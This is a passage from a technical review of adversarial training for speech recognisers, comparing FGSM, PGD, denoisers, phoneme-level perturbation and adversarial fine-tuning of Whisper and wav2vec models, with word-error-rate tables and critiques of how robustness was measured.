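| Channel distortion | 6.41 | 5.79 | 5.25 | 4.89 | 5.60 |
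| Noise and channel distortion | 18.11 | 14.75 | 15.80 | 13.09 | 14.89 |
| Average | 11.05 | 9.49 | 9.70 | 8.50 | 9.48 |

FGSM training lowered the average WER from 11.05% to 9.49%, a relative reduction of 14.1%. About nine-tenths of this came from the hardest test speech, which had both noise and channel distortion (the speech came through a different microphone). WER on that speech fell from 18.11% to 14.75%. On clean speech, WER rose from 3.21% to 3.51%, but this barely affects the average because only one test utterance in fourteen is clean.

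FGSM training seems to help more with microphone differences than with noise. It reduced WER by a relative 9.7% on speech with channel distortion alone and by 3.9% on speech with noise alone. This may be because a microphone strengthens some frequency bands and weakens others, which adds a roughly constant amount to each logarithmic feature, and FGSM also moves every feature by a fixed amount. Added noise changes the features a lot in pauses but hardly at all during loud speech. Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

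They repeated the experiment on CHiME-4, which includes real recordings made with a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and on streets. With ε = 0.1, WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82% on the real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on simulated ones. It fell in all four places, most on the bus (43.95% to 41.00%) and least on the street (18.68% to 18.23%). The relative reduction of 5 to 6% is less than half that on Aurora-4, but it shows that the benefit extends to noise recorded together with the speech.

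### Random perturbations of the same size

FGSM training gives the model twice as many weight updates and more varied data. Either could lower WER even if the direction of the perturbation made no difference. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing each gradient sign with a random one, keeping the perturbation size and the number of updates the same.

They ran this control together with teacher-student training. A teacher network first learns from clean recordings. A student network is then trained on noisy versions of the same utterances to match both the correct labels and the teacher's output on the clean versions. This method alone lowered the average WER to 9.70%. Adding random perturbations lowered it to 9.48%, and adding FGSM perturbations instead lowered it to 8.50%. Random perturbations account for only about 0.2 points of the 1.2-point reduction from FGSM, so most of the gain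 came from the direction of the perturbation.

Random perturbations lowered WER only on speech with both noise and channel distortion, and raised it on the other three kinds. With a teacher, FGSM again raised WER on clean speech, from 2.86% to 3.08%, but this was still below the original baseline of 3.21%. A developer with matching clean and noisy recordings could therefore use a teacher to offset the increase.

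Sun and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also used a small dataset and a kind of recogniser that is no longer used. Their results don't show how much FGSM would improve a model already trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of varied speech.

### Perturbing a phoneme representation

*Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that starts from a pre-trained model and perturbs a deeper layer. The aim was to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that often comes with adversarial training. Earlier work on text and images had suggested that clean accuracy and robustness can improve together if adversarial examples stay close to the distribution of real ones. Qi and colleagues therefore perturbed a representation of phonemes,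 the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. They expected these perturbations to stay closer to realistic speech than changes to the waveform would.

Their recogniser, SpeechLM, has a first network that turns audio into a phoneme representation *z* and a second network that turns *z* into text. The method, known as WAPAT, freezes the first network and trains the second as follows:

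1. Make an altered copy of the recording by changing its pitch, adding recorded noise, removing a frequency band, silencing short stretches or adding reverberation.
2. Compute the phoneme representations *z* of the original and *z*ₐ of the copy, and move *z* to a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradients η and ηₐ of the CTC loss at the two representations.
4. Use them to compute the perturbation

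$$\delta = \nabla_z\Big[L_{\text{CTC}}(z,y) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z+\eta)\,\|\,p(z_a+\eta_a)\big)\Big]$$

5. Add δ to *z*, clip the result to the budget, and update the weights using the correct transcript.

The first term in the brackets is the usual one, which raises the recognition loss. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Subtracting it favours perturbations that have a similar effect on the original and the altered copy. Qi and colleagues added this term because adversarial examples tend to lie close to a decision boundary, where a slight further change can undo them. The method uses the altered copy only to choose the perturbation and never trains the model on it directly.

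They fine-tuned SpeechLM on 100 hours of audiobooks from LibriSpeech, then tested it on ESB, a benchmark that includes meetings, parliamentary speeches, talks and company earnings calls. The ESB score is the average WER over eight datasets, excluding LibriSpeech. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 36.47%. Phoneme perturbations without the altered copies lowered it to 35.18%, and the full method lowered it to 32.58%. WER on the clean LibriSpeech test set barely changed, from 3.34% to 3.32%. Halving the chosen perturbation budget ε raised the ESB score to 34.42%, and increasing ε by half raised it to 33.24%.

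The next table compares the method with alternatives. SpecAugment masks parts of the frequency features during training, WavAugment trains directly on the altered copies, and DEMUCS removes noise before recognition. AdvEx is adversarial training on the waveform. The table's averages are calculated from the individual dataset results, because some of the averages that Qi and colleagues print differ from the calculated ones by up to 1.2 points.

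| Method | LibriSpeech clean test | CHiME-4 | Other seven datasets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment | 3.32 | 45.49 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| WavAugment | 3.34 | 35.65 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| AdvEx | 3.36 | 46.10 | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| DEMUCS | 3.33 | 33.57 | 35.8 | 35.5 |
| WAPAT | 3.32 | 32.68 | 32.6 | 32.6 |

More than two-thirds of WAPAT's advantage over adversarial training on the waveform comes from CHiME-4. The three methods that do well on that dataset all use recorded noise in training or remove noise from the input. Recorded noise may therefore explain much of WAPAT's gain there, even though WAPAT uses it only in the steering term. On the other seven datasets, WAPAT was about one point better than AdvEx, SpecAugment and WavAugment, a modest but useful gain for a model trained only on audiobooks.

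The waveform method did no better than SpecAugment, whereas Sun and colleagues obtained a 14% reduction on Aurora-4. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this discrepancy. Sun and colleagues perturbed features and trained on noisy speech, while Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on clean audiobooks.

### Keywords, accents and single letters

Keyword spotters, which listen for a phrase such as a voice assistant's name, can miss the phrase or react to something else. According to the survey *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), retraining one such model on FGSM examples greatly reduced both kinds of error. The survey also covers a method that adds an adversarial penalty to the loss instead of retraining on adversarial examples. With a small convolutional model, the penalty worked better for distant and noisy speech.

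Recent work on keywords sometimes uses "adversarial" in a different sense. *GraphemeAug* (Zhang, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) inserts, deletes or replaces letters in a keyword and uses synthetic speech to produce words that sound nearly the same. Training on these words gave a 61% improvement, on synthetic near misses, in a measure of how well the model separates keywords from other words. It did not harm performance on real keywords or background sound. Like FGSM examples, these words lie close to the model's decision boundary, but the method finds them by editing spelling, not by using gradients. A person can also hear that the word has changed, so the correct label changes too.

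*Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of the frequency features to mask, targeting those that reveal the accent. In experiments with Whisper on English and Persian, this lowered WER compared with both ordinary fine-tuning and SpecAugment, especially on accents absent from the training data. Because the method hides information instead of adding a loss-raising perturbation, the result is stronger evidence for gradient-guided augmentation in general than for adversarial training.

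Zaatiti, Hajri and colleagues (2025) used PGD training in *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations*. Their classifier assigns a recording of a single Arabic letter with its vowel mark to one of 112 classes. They hoped that PGD training would help with differences in speaking speed, microphones and background noise, but they measured robustness with PGD perturbations. Accuracy under these perturbations was 32% before adversarial training, and they report that the training limited the drop in accuracy to 9%. Accuracy on unperturbed test recordings fell from 66% to 58.96%. That is a large loss for a tool meant to judge learners' pronunciation, and a PGD test can't show whether the tool works better in a noisy classroom.

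### Does training on noise protect against attack?

If adversarial training can help with noise, training on noise might also help against attacks. Adding noise takes much less computation than generating adversarial examples, and many developers already do it. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with four recognisers: one built on wav2vec 2.0, one transformer, and two smaller sequence-to-sequence models that relied less on pre-training. They trained each on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: without augmentation, with small speed changes, and with speed changes, background noise and reverberation together.

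They then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 300 recordings, with full access to each model and up to 3,000 steps. The attack succeeded only if the recogniser output the attacker's exact sentence. They also measured the segmental SNR, the average SNR over short frames. A lower value means the attack needed a louder perturbation. In the table, "none" means no augmentation and "full" means speed changes, noise and reverberation.

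| Recogniser | WER on noisy speech, none → full | Attack success, none → full | Segmental SNR, none → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 18.5 → 18.3 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 9.3 → 6.7 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 19.4 → 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 28.9 → 27.6 dB |

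Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness and should be standard practice. Their results for the two sequence-to-sequence models partly support this. Attacks on these models needed perturbations with roughly 35 to 50% more amplitude, and the models also improved the most on noisy speech. But even the most resistant model output the attacker's exact sentence three times out of four, and augmentation made little difference to the wav2vec model and the transformer.

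For the wav2vec model, speed changes alone lowered the segmental SNR to 14.1 dB, a bigger improvement than the full augmentation gave. This doesn't fit the idea that noise was responsible. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that more varied data may matter as well as noise. Differences between training runs could also explain this result, since the comparison has only one trained model for each combination of recogniser and augmentation.

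Pizzi and colleagues later extended the study to two more attacks. One, by Alzantot and colleagues, searches with a genetic algorithm and needs no gradients. The other, Kenansville, removes faint parts of the signal. Their published examples follow the same pattern. In one Alzantot example, WER was 57% without augmentation, 43% with speed changes and 29% with full augmentation, at the same segmental SNR. These recordings were selected, so they are weak evidence of the average effect.

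### Why the speaker results look different

Jati and colleagues found that training on white noise did not protect their speaker identifier against attack. Their experiment measured something different from the one on recognisers, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

A targeted attack on a recogniser has to produce a whole sentence, and a single wrong word counts as failure. In one of Pizzi and colleagues' examples, the speaker says "they of course must all be altered" and the attacker wants "look at that he held out his hand". The recogniser with full augmentation output "look at that he'll be out of it". The attack failed by their measure, but the transcript was still unrelated to what the speaker said. An attack on a speaker identifier succeeds if any other speaker scores highest, so a little extra resistance is less likely to stop it.

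The two studies also treat perturbation size differently. Pizzi and colleagues let the attack find a small perturbation that worked and then measured it, so they could detect a modest increase in the size needed. Jati and colleagues fixed the maximum size in advance and measured accuracy. If noise training raised the change an attack needs from 0.0005 to 0.00075 per sample, the attacker would need 50% more amplitude. But with a maximum of 0.002, the attack would still succeed, and accuracy would be zero both before and after the training.

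The kind of noise used in training probably matters too. To a first approximation, an adversarial perturbation of a ten-second recording has about 400 times the effect of white noise at the same SNR, so it can do equal harm at a level 52 dB lower. If the most white noise a model can tolerate is at an SNR of 10 dB, then by this estimate its limit for adversarial perturbations is 62 dB. Jati and colleagues' attack, at about 30 dB, has some 40 times the amplitude of a perturbation at that limit. Recorded noise and reverberation concentrate their energy in fewer directions than white noise does, and many of those directions overlap with speech, so training on them may give somewhat more protection. Pizzi and colleagues did not train a model on white noise, so their experiment can't separate this effect from the others.

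### Recognisers that already cope well with noise

A recogniser that copes better with noise is not necessarily harder to attack. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared Whisper, a pre-trained recogniser, with a transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. Whisper-small is close to that transformer in size and in accuracy on clean speech. With white noise as powerful as the speech, the LibriSpeech model had a WER of 89.1%, and the multilingual Whisper-small had 52.0%. Under an untargeted PGD attack at 35 dB, their WERs were almost equal, at 75.9% and 75.4%.

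Whisper's varied training data had greatly improved its performance in noise but barely affected its resistance to this attack. The largest Whisper model did better on both tests, but its WER was still higher under the attack (45.3%) than in the white noise (32.6%), even though the noise had about 3,000 times the power of the adversarial perturbation.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) made a wider comparison of recognisers, under 114 conditions that included background noise, echo, accents, audio effects and white-box PGD attacks at SNRs from 10 to 40 dB. The table shows some of its English results. The corruption score is the average increase in WER without an attacker, adjusted for the difficulty of each condition, so lower is better.

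| Recogniser | WER on clean speech | Corruption score | Added WER under PGD, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 15.0 | 69.1 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 |

The models in the table that handle ordinary corruption best are more vulnerable to attack, while wav2vec 2.0 has the worst corruption score and the best resistance to PGD. Architecture may explain part of this, since CTC models such as wav2vec 2.0 are less prone than Whisper to inserting invented text, but it isn't the whole explanation, because a CTC version of Parakeet lost 71.2 points under attack. Whisper-base is one exception to the pattern, as it did poorly on both measures.

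None of these models had adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues. But it means that a good score in noise can't replace a test under attack. Training that targets both kinds of robustness can improve both, but developers still need to measure each one.

Error rates on ordinary speech already differ by accent. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tested a wav2vec 2.0 model on 700 English recordings from seven accent groups. On unaltered recordings, WER ranged from 19.4% for US speakers to 40.7% for Indian speakers, a gap of 21.3 points. An ordinary PGD attack at about 60 dB widened the gap between the best and worst groups to 29.7 points. A version that pushed the model's internal features along directions associated with accent widened it to 31.8 points, but random directions widened it nearly as much, to 30.9.

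The ordinary attack raised WER by similar proportions for US speakers (46%) and Indian speakers (39%), so the gap widened mostly because the two groups started with different error rates. Speakers whom the recogniser already transcribes poorly still have the largest absolute increase in errors. Parekh also cites earlier work in which adversarial training increased differences between demographic groups. Sun and colleagues and Qi and colleagues report WER by dataset or recording condition, not by accent, so their average gains could hide losses for some speakers.

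## Attacks on adversarially trained recognisers, 2020 to 2022

Sun and colleagues never attacked the recognisers they had trained on FGSM examples. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) reported an early attack on adversarially trained recognisers, using six models that recognise single keywords. Adversarial training made these models less sensitive to the attack, but the researchers regarded the experiment as preliminary and warned against treating it as strong evidence of a defence. Tests on whole transcripts followed from 2020.

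### A one-step attack on frequency features

Kürzinger and colleagues trained recognisers that had both a CTC output and a decoder on TEDlium v2, which contains over 200 hours of recorded talks. They tested the recognisers against FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on each frequency feature. The training perturbations had random sizes between 0 and 0.3.

An attack computed from only a few tokens leaves most of the sentence intact, because the decoder relies on a different stretch of audio for each token. WER counts every word, so an untargeted attack has to reach all of them. Adding up the loss over the whole sentence doesn't guarantee this, because a few tokens with steep gradients can dominate the sum. The moving-window attack computes a gradient *g*ᵢ for each short window of tokens and rescales it before adding:

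$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_1}\Big)$$

Dividing by the L1 norm gives every window the same total weight. The windows were four tokens long and moved two tokens at a time, so most tokens fell into two windows.

The table gives WER in percent when the CTC output and the decoder had equal weight in transcription and no language model helped.

| Test speech | Baseline | Trained on decoder perturbations | Trained on combined CTC and decoder perturbations |
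|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 18.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 89.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| White noise, 30 dB | 21.3 | 18.9 | 18.7 |
| White noise, 5 dB | 68.3 | 65.0 | 65.8 |

In their summary, Kürzinger and colleagues report that WER fell to 55% under attack and improved by 1.8 points, from 18.3%, on unaltered speech. The 55% seems to be a character error rate, since their lowest WER under attack is 56.8%. The 1.8 points come from comparing a baseline that had a language model with an adversarially trained recogniser that had none. The improvement is 1.7 points when both have a language model and 2.1 when neither does.

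The change of architecture, rather than adversarial training, could explain some or all of the improvement on unaltered speech. The baseline was a ready-made model with 50 million parameters, while the adversarially trained models had 14 million, and there was no ordinarily trained model of the smaller size for comparison. Kürzinger and colleagues also don't state which model they used to compute the test perturbations. If they used the baseline, the test was only a transfer attack on the adversarially trained models.

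FGSM is a weak test. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on an undefended recogniser that changed each waveform sample by at most 0.01. The recogniser's WER was 11.6% under FGSM, 63.6% under PGD-7 and 97.8% under PGD-500, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it seem fairly robust.

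### Two error rates for a targeted attack

A targeted attack on a recogniser can fail to produce the attacker's phrase and still ruin the transcript. Researchers therefore measure the output's word error rate (WER) against both what the speaker said (the truth WER) and what the attacker wanted (the target WER). A good defence keeps the truth WER low and the target WER high.

In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the speaker says "this is the human ASR output", the attacker wants "transfer $1000 from my account", and the recogniser outputs "transfer a sand from my account". No word matches the speech, so the truth WER is 100%. The output differs from the attacker's five-word phrase by one substitution and one insertion, so the target WER is 40%. Two unrelated sentences usually have a WER near 100%, so a target WER at that level means the attack produced none of the phrase.

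Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, reported both rates but did not test adversarial training. They set it aside because it can fail against attacks not used in training and needs careful tuning. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, wrote that adversarial training was rare at the time because strong attacks on recognisers take much longer to compute than attacks on classifiers.

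Żelasko and colleagues tested two other defences instead. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input, and works better if the recogniser was also trained on noisy speech. A vocoder reduces the recording to frequency features and generates a new waveform from them, which may remove the perturbation. The recognisers were DeepSpeech 2 and a transformer, both trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The table shows results on 100 recordings for a targeted attack designed to be hard to hear.

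| Recogniser and defence | Clean WER | Truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, none | 10.9 | 102.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise in training and use | 14.7 | 97.0 | 86.7 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise in training and vocoder | 17.0 | 37.2 | 102.4 |
| The same, attacker also has the vocoder's gradients | 17.5 | 97.6 | 93.0 |
| Transformer, none | 4.4 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| Transformer, noise in training and vocoder | 5.2 | 15.8 | 101.7 |

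Measured by target WER, smoothing nearly defeated the attack on DeepSpeech 2, but the truth WER was still 97%. A voice assistant would no longer have carried out the attacker's command, but a dictation program would still have got almost every word wrong. The vocoder did well on both measures until the attacker could compute gradients through it. Żelasko and colleagues ran that adaptive attack only on DeepSpeech 2 because it took too much computation on the larger transformer. The 15.8% therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the vocoder.

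Żelasko and colleagues also aimed their FGSM and PGD-7 attacks at a target phrase. The attacks never produced that phrase, so the researchers counted the resulting errors as denial of service, meaning any damage to the transcript. But an attacker who only wants errors would raise the loss on the true transcript directly, which may do more harm.

One result on the transformer suggests that the substitute can be unreliable. At a budget of 0.01, FGSM produced a truth WER of 65.3% and PGD-7 only 22.6%, although PGD-7 takes more steps. The transformer had been trained with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from each correct label to the wrong ones. Retraining without label smoothing reversed the order, with 22.2% under FGSM and 58.6% under PGD-7. The PGD-7 figure for the original model may therefore be low because the attack worked badly on it, and a longer or untargeted attack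 might have found the errors that FGSM found.

### Training a denoiser with the recogniser

The following year, Joshi and colleagues did test adversarial training, on the same 100 recordings. Their recogniser was a conformer, a network that combines convolution with the attention mechanism of a transformer, and it was also trained on all of LibriSpeech. They fine-tuned it adversarially instead of training it that way from the start, which tends not to converge for speech. The training attack was PGD-7, with a budget drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.02, favouring small values.

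They also built a denoiser, a network that takes a perturbed waveform and tries to return the clean one. It first learned from a stored collection of PGD examples made with 10 to 200 steps. An attacker with full access can compute gradients through both networks, so Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned the denoiser *g* and the recogniser *f* as one system:

$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

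In the unfrozen version, training updates both the denoiser's parameters φ and the recogniser's parameters θ. In the frozen version, it updates only φ, and the recogniser keeps the weights it learned from ordinary speech. Both versions use perturbations computed through the whole system.

The table gives results at a test budget of 0.01, which corresponds to an SNR of about 14 dB for speech with an RMS level of 0.05. All the attacks were targeted and white-box. The last column shows target WER, and the other figures are measured against the true text.

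| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-500 | PGD-500, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.5 | 11.6 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 40.7 |
| Smoothing only | 4.7 | 13.1 | 65.7 | 101.4 | 16.4 |
| Denoiser, stored examples only | 5.0 | 21.7 | 40.6 | 94.1 | 55.4 |
| Recogniser fine-tuned alone | 4.7 | 20.5 | 40.4 | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| Denoiser and recogniser, unfrozen | 5.2 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 62.4 | 97.9 |
| Denoiser, recogniser frozen | 5.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 25.4 | 100.1 |

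Every defended system also used a little random smoothing, which did not help on its own. The gains in the lower rows therefore come from the training.

The recogniser defended by fine-tuning alone had a higher WER than the undefended one under FGSM (20.5% against 11.6%), but did better under both PGD attacks. Under PGD-500, the attacker almost never obtained the chosen phrase, though the recogniser still got about two words in three wrong.

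Adding the denoiser made a much larger difference, and freezing the recogniser made the system far more resistant to the long attack. Joshi and colleagues froze the recogniser to protect its accuracy on ordinary speech, yet the frozen version had the higher clean WER. That difference amounts to only about eight words, since 100 LibriSpeech recordings contain roughly 2,000, but the 37-point difference under PGD-500 is too large to dismiss. One possible but untested explanation is that a frozen recogniser works only on input that resembles ordinary speech, so the denoiser has to remove the perturbation. If both networks are trained, they may learn to handle seven-step perturbations without removing them.

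The abstract says the frozen version raises the truth WER under PGD-7 by an average of 22.3 points, but the full results show a fall of that size, averaged over five budgets. They also show the limits of the defence. With a budget of 0.1, five times the largest used in fine-tuning, the frozen version's truth WER under PGD-500 was 82.8%. The attacker came closer to the chosen phrase with the recogniser fine-tuned alone than with the undefended one (target WER of 10.0% against 16.5%). At that budget, however, the perturbation can be louder than the speech, and any listener would notice it.

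### Larger losses on ordinary speech

Clean WER rose by about one point for Joshi and colleagues, but by much more in other multi-step experiments of the period. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021), a study of sounds that block automatic transcription of conversations, fine-tuned DeepSpeech on batches that were half clean and half perturbed by three-step PGD, with the perturbation capped at 0.008 of each recording's peak. By the time the researchers stopped training, WER under an untargeted ten-step attack had fallen from 100.9% to 82.8%, while clean WER had risen from 11.3% to 18.7%.

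*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports a steeper trade-off for a recogniser built with Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit. The researchers trained the recogniser with ten-step PGD and tested it against ten examples of their own targeted attack.

| Training budget ε | Clean WER | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 10 of 10 |
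| 0.002 | 19.8% | 3 of 10 |
| 0.004 | 31.5% | 1 of 10 |
| 0.006 | 58.2% | 0 of 10 |

The last row hardly shows a defence, because a recogniser that gets more than half of ordinary speech wrong will also fail to recognise most attackers' commands. The ten examples also seem to come from the original model, which would make this a transfer test. Training on only five hours of speech took about ten days on six graphics cards, and the researchers concluded that companies would accept neither the lost accuracy nor the computation.

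The small dataset probably contributed to the loss of accuracy. The conformer had learned from almost 200 times as much speech before its adversarial fine-tuning, and many of its training perturbations were far smaller than 0.002. No experiment varied these factors separately.

Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023), in *MIXPGD*, used an extremely small budget, limiting each change to 0.00004. This gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 62 dB if the limit applies to a waveform with an RMS level of 0.05. They trained a CTC recogniser on LibriSpeech and used untargeted attacks.

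| Training | Clean WER | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| FGSM | 33.7 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| PGD | 33.2 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| mixPGD | 29.0 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

FGSM training protected the model as well as PGD training here, as the linear approximation would predict for such a small budget. In contrast, the speaker identifier of Jati and colleagues had 0% accuracy under PGD after FGSM training. Huq and colleagues designed mixPGD to raise the CTC loss while pushing the output on the perturbed recording away from the output on the clean one. It beat PGD training by 4.3 points under PGD-20, but it was already 4.1 points better on clean speech. The attack added just over six points to each model's error rate, so the main benefit of mixPGD was avoiding the loss of clean accuracy.

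### Perturbations computed before training

Testing every model on one stored set of adversarial examples can save computation but can also be badly misleading, as Hossen and Hei (2022) showed in *aaeCAPTCHA*. The paper proposed protecting websites by adding adversarial perturbations to audio CAPTCHAs, spoken puzzles used to tell people from programs. The person trying to get past the CAPTCHA uses the recogniser.

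Hossen and Hei tested whether training could defeat the CAPTCHA scheme. They perturbed a training set once, using 50 PGD steps against the original DeepSpeech, and then trained DeepSpeech on the result. This is weaker than standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations as the weights change. On CAPTCHAs made with the original model, the trained recogniser had a WER of 39.3% and transcribed 13.2% of them perfectly. When Hossen and Hei ran the same attack against the trained model, its WER rose to 100.5% and it solved none of the CAPTCHAs. The average SNR fell only from 15.9 to 15.7 dB, so the perturbations were barely louder.

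DeepSpeech had learned to handle one set of perturbations but failed on a new set of the same size. A transfer test can overstate robustness just as much for a model trained on fresh perturbations. In experiments by Huq and colleagues, a 50-step attack computed on another recogniser raised the PGD-trained model's WER only 0.2 points above its clean level, while a 20-step white-box attack raised it by 6.4 points.

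### Robustness without adversarial examples

In *Hear No Evil*, Das and Chau (2022) looked for a way to resist targeted attacks with less computation. They used multi-task training, in which one encoder serves several outputs and learns from all their losses. Their encoder fed a CTC output, a decoder and a classifier that distinguished US from Indian accents. They hoped that features useful for several tasks would be harder to manipulate. Their method needs no attack steps during training, so it avoids most of the computation that PGD training requires.

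They fine-tuned a pre-trained conformer on about 260,000 recordings from Mozilla's public Common Voice dataset. They tested it with a white-box targeted PGD attack that limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 2.0. The table gives target WER in percent, so higher values are better for the defender.

| Outputs in training | Output used to transcribe | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
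| CTC | CTC | 37.5 | 15.2 | 7.1 |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.4 | 72.3 | 49.8 |
| CTC and decoder | Both equally | 61.6 | 37.5 | 20.4 |
| CTC and decoder | Decoder | 100.0 | 81.3 | 63.3 |
| CTC, decoder and accent | Decoder | 100.7 | 85.1 | 67.0 |

Attackers could easily control the CTC output, and through it the combined transcript. Das and Chau suggest that this is because CTC models tend to concentrate their probability in sharp peaks, which lets an attacker induce overconfident scores. Training with CTC and then discarding its output raised the target WER at 2,000 steps by 13.5 points over a decoder trained alone. Adding the accent task raised it by only another 3.7 points, which is weak support for their conclusion that combining very different tasks matters most.

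Clean accuracy didn't suffer in the version for which the paper reports it, a model with a decoder and an accent classifier. Its clean WER was 15.9%, compared with 16.6% for the decoder alone. But the paper includes no adversarially trained model, and its only figures under attack are for target WER, which can be 67% even when the transcript contains nothing the speaker said.

### More steps than in training

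Das and Chau's best model appeared immune to targeted attacks after 500 attack steps. After 2,000, the attacker could make it output about a third of the target text, and the word error rate against that text was still falling. If Das and Chau had stopped at 500 steps, as Joshi and colleagues did, they would have reported a complete defence against targeted attacks.

Attacks with few steps can also overstate the robustness of adversarially trained recognisers. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of attack steps from the 7 used in fine-tuning to 500, the truth WER rose from 12.2% to 62.4% for the unfrozen system and from 10.3% to 25.4% for the frozen one. They did not test between 7 and 500 steps or above 500, so a longer attack might raise the frozen system's WER further. They also kept the step size at a fifth of the budget, which is too coarse for fine adjustments near the end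 of a long attack. Huq and colleagues found little change between 20 and 100 steps, but their budget was 250 times smaller.

Running more steps towards a target phrase also doesn't show how a recogniser would fare against a long untargeted attack, and Joshi and colleagues ran no untargeted attacks. Results for one recogniser can't be assumed to hold for others, either. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared many attacks across several architectures and found that their relative strength varied considerably between architectures. An attack that is strong against a CTC model may therefore be a poor test of a model with a decoder. Whisper, which has a decoder, came out only in late 2022, and Nafez and colleagues published their adversarial fine-tuning of it in 2026.

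## Adversarial fine-tuning of large pretrained recognisers

Many organisations build a speech recogniser by taking a public model pretrained on a huge collection of speech, such as Whisper, and fine-tuning it on their own recordings. They usually keep the result private. An attacker can't compute gradients on secret weights, so secrecy seems to offer some protection. Nafez and colleagues measured how much it offers and how much adversarial fine-tuning adds.

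### Attacks on the public model carry over

They used four public models. Whisper-Medium and Whisper-Large-v3-Turbo are encoder-decoder models, while Wav2vec 2.0 Large XLSR and MMS-1B, both from Meta, use CTC. They fine-tuned each model separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, for four epochs on about 30 hours of Common Voice speech per language. This gave twelve private recognisers, and they tested each on about four hours of speech.

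The simulated attacker has the recording, its correct transcript and full access to the public model, but never queries the private one. The attack runs 50 steps of PGD with momentum on the public model at an SNR of 27 dB, halving the step size whenever the loss has not risen for ten steps. The private model then transcribes the perturbed recording.

The private models had an average word error rate (WER) of 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% on speech perturbed against the public models. Nafez and colleagues describe this attack as close to white-box strength, but they report no white-box attack on the ordinarily fine-tuned models, so the size of the gap is unknown. The same perturbations produced an average WER of 136% on the public models.

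More fine-tuning data hardly improves robustness to the transferred attack. In a separate experiment, Whisper-Medium and the wav2vec model were fine-tuned on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech and tested along the way. Clean WER fell steadily, but between 30 and 1,000 hours, WER under the transferred attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%.

The attacker needs to know which public model the organisation started from, or at least its type. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on one wav2vec 2.0 model. These raised the WER of HuBERT, a similar CTC model, from 2% to as much as 19%, but barely affected Whisper-small.

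All the attacks in the study are untargeted and digital, with a new perturbation for each recording. They suit someone who wants to keep a recording out of keyword search results or get it past automatic moderation. Nafez and colleagues didn't test perturbations played through a loudspeaker.

### Standard adversarial fine-tuning

Standard adversarial fine-tuning starts from the public weights and runs the usual training loop, using PGD to attack the current version of the private model. Nafez and colleagues compared this with their method, TransferBreaker. The table gives WER in percent, averaged over the three languages.

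| Model | Test speech | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium | Clean | 15.6 | 19.0 | 17.8 |
| | Transferred attack | 93.4 | 48.4 | 27.5 |
| Whisper-Large-v3-Turbo | Clean | 15.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 |
| | Transferred attack | 83.4 | 43.4 | 26.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Clean | 18.3 | 24.0 | 22.4 |
| | Transferred attack | 100.4 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
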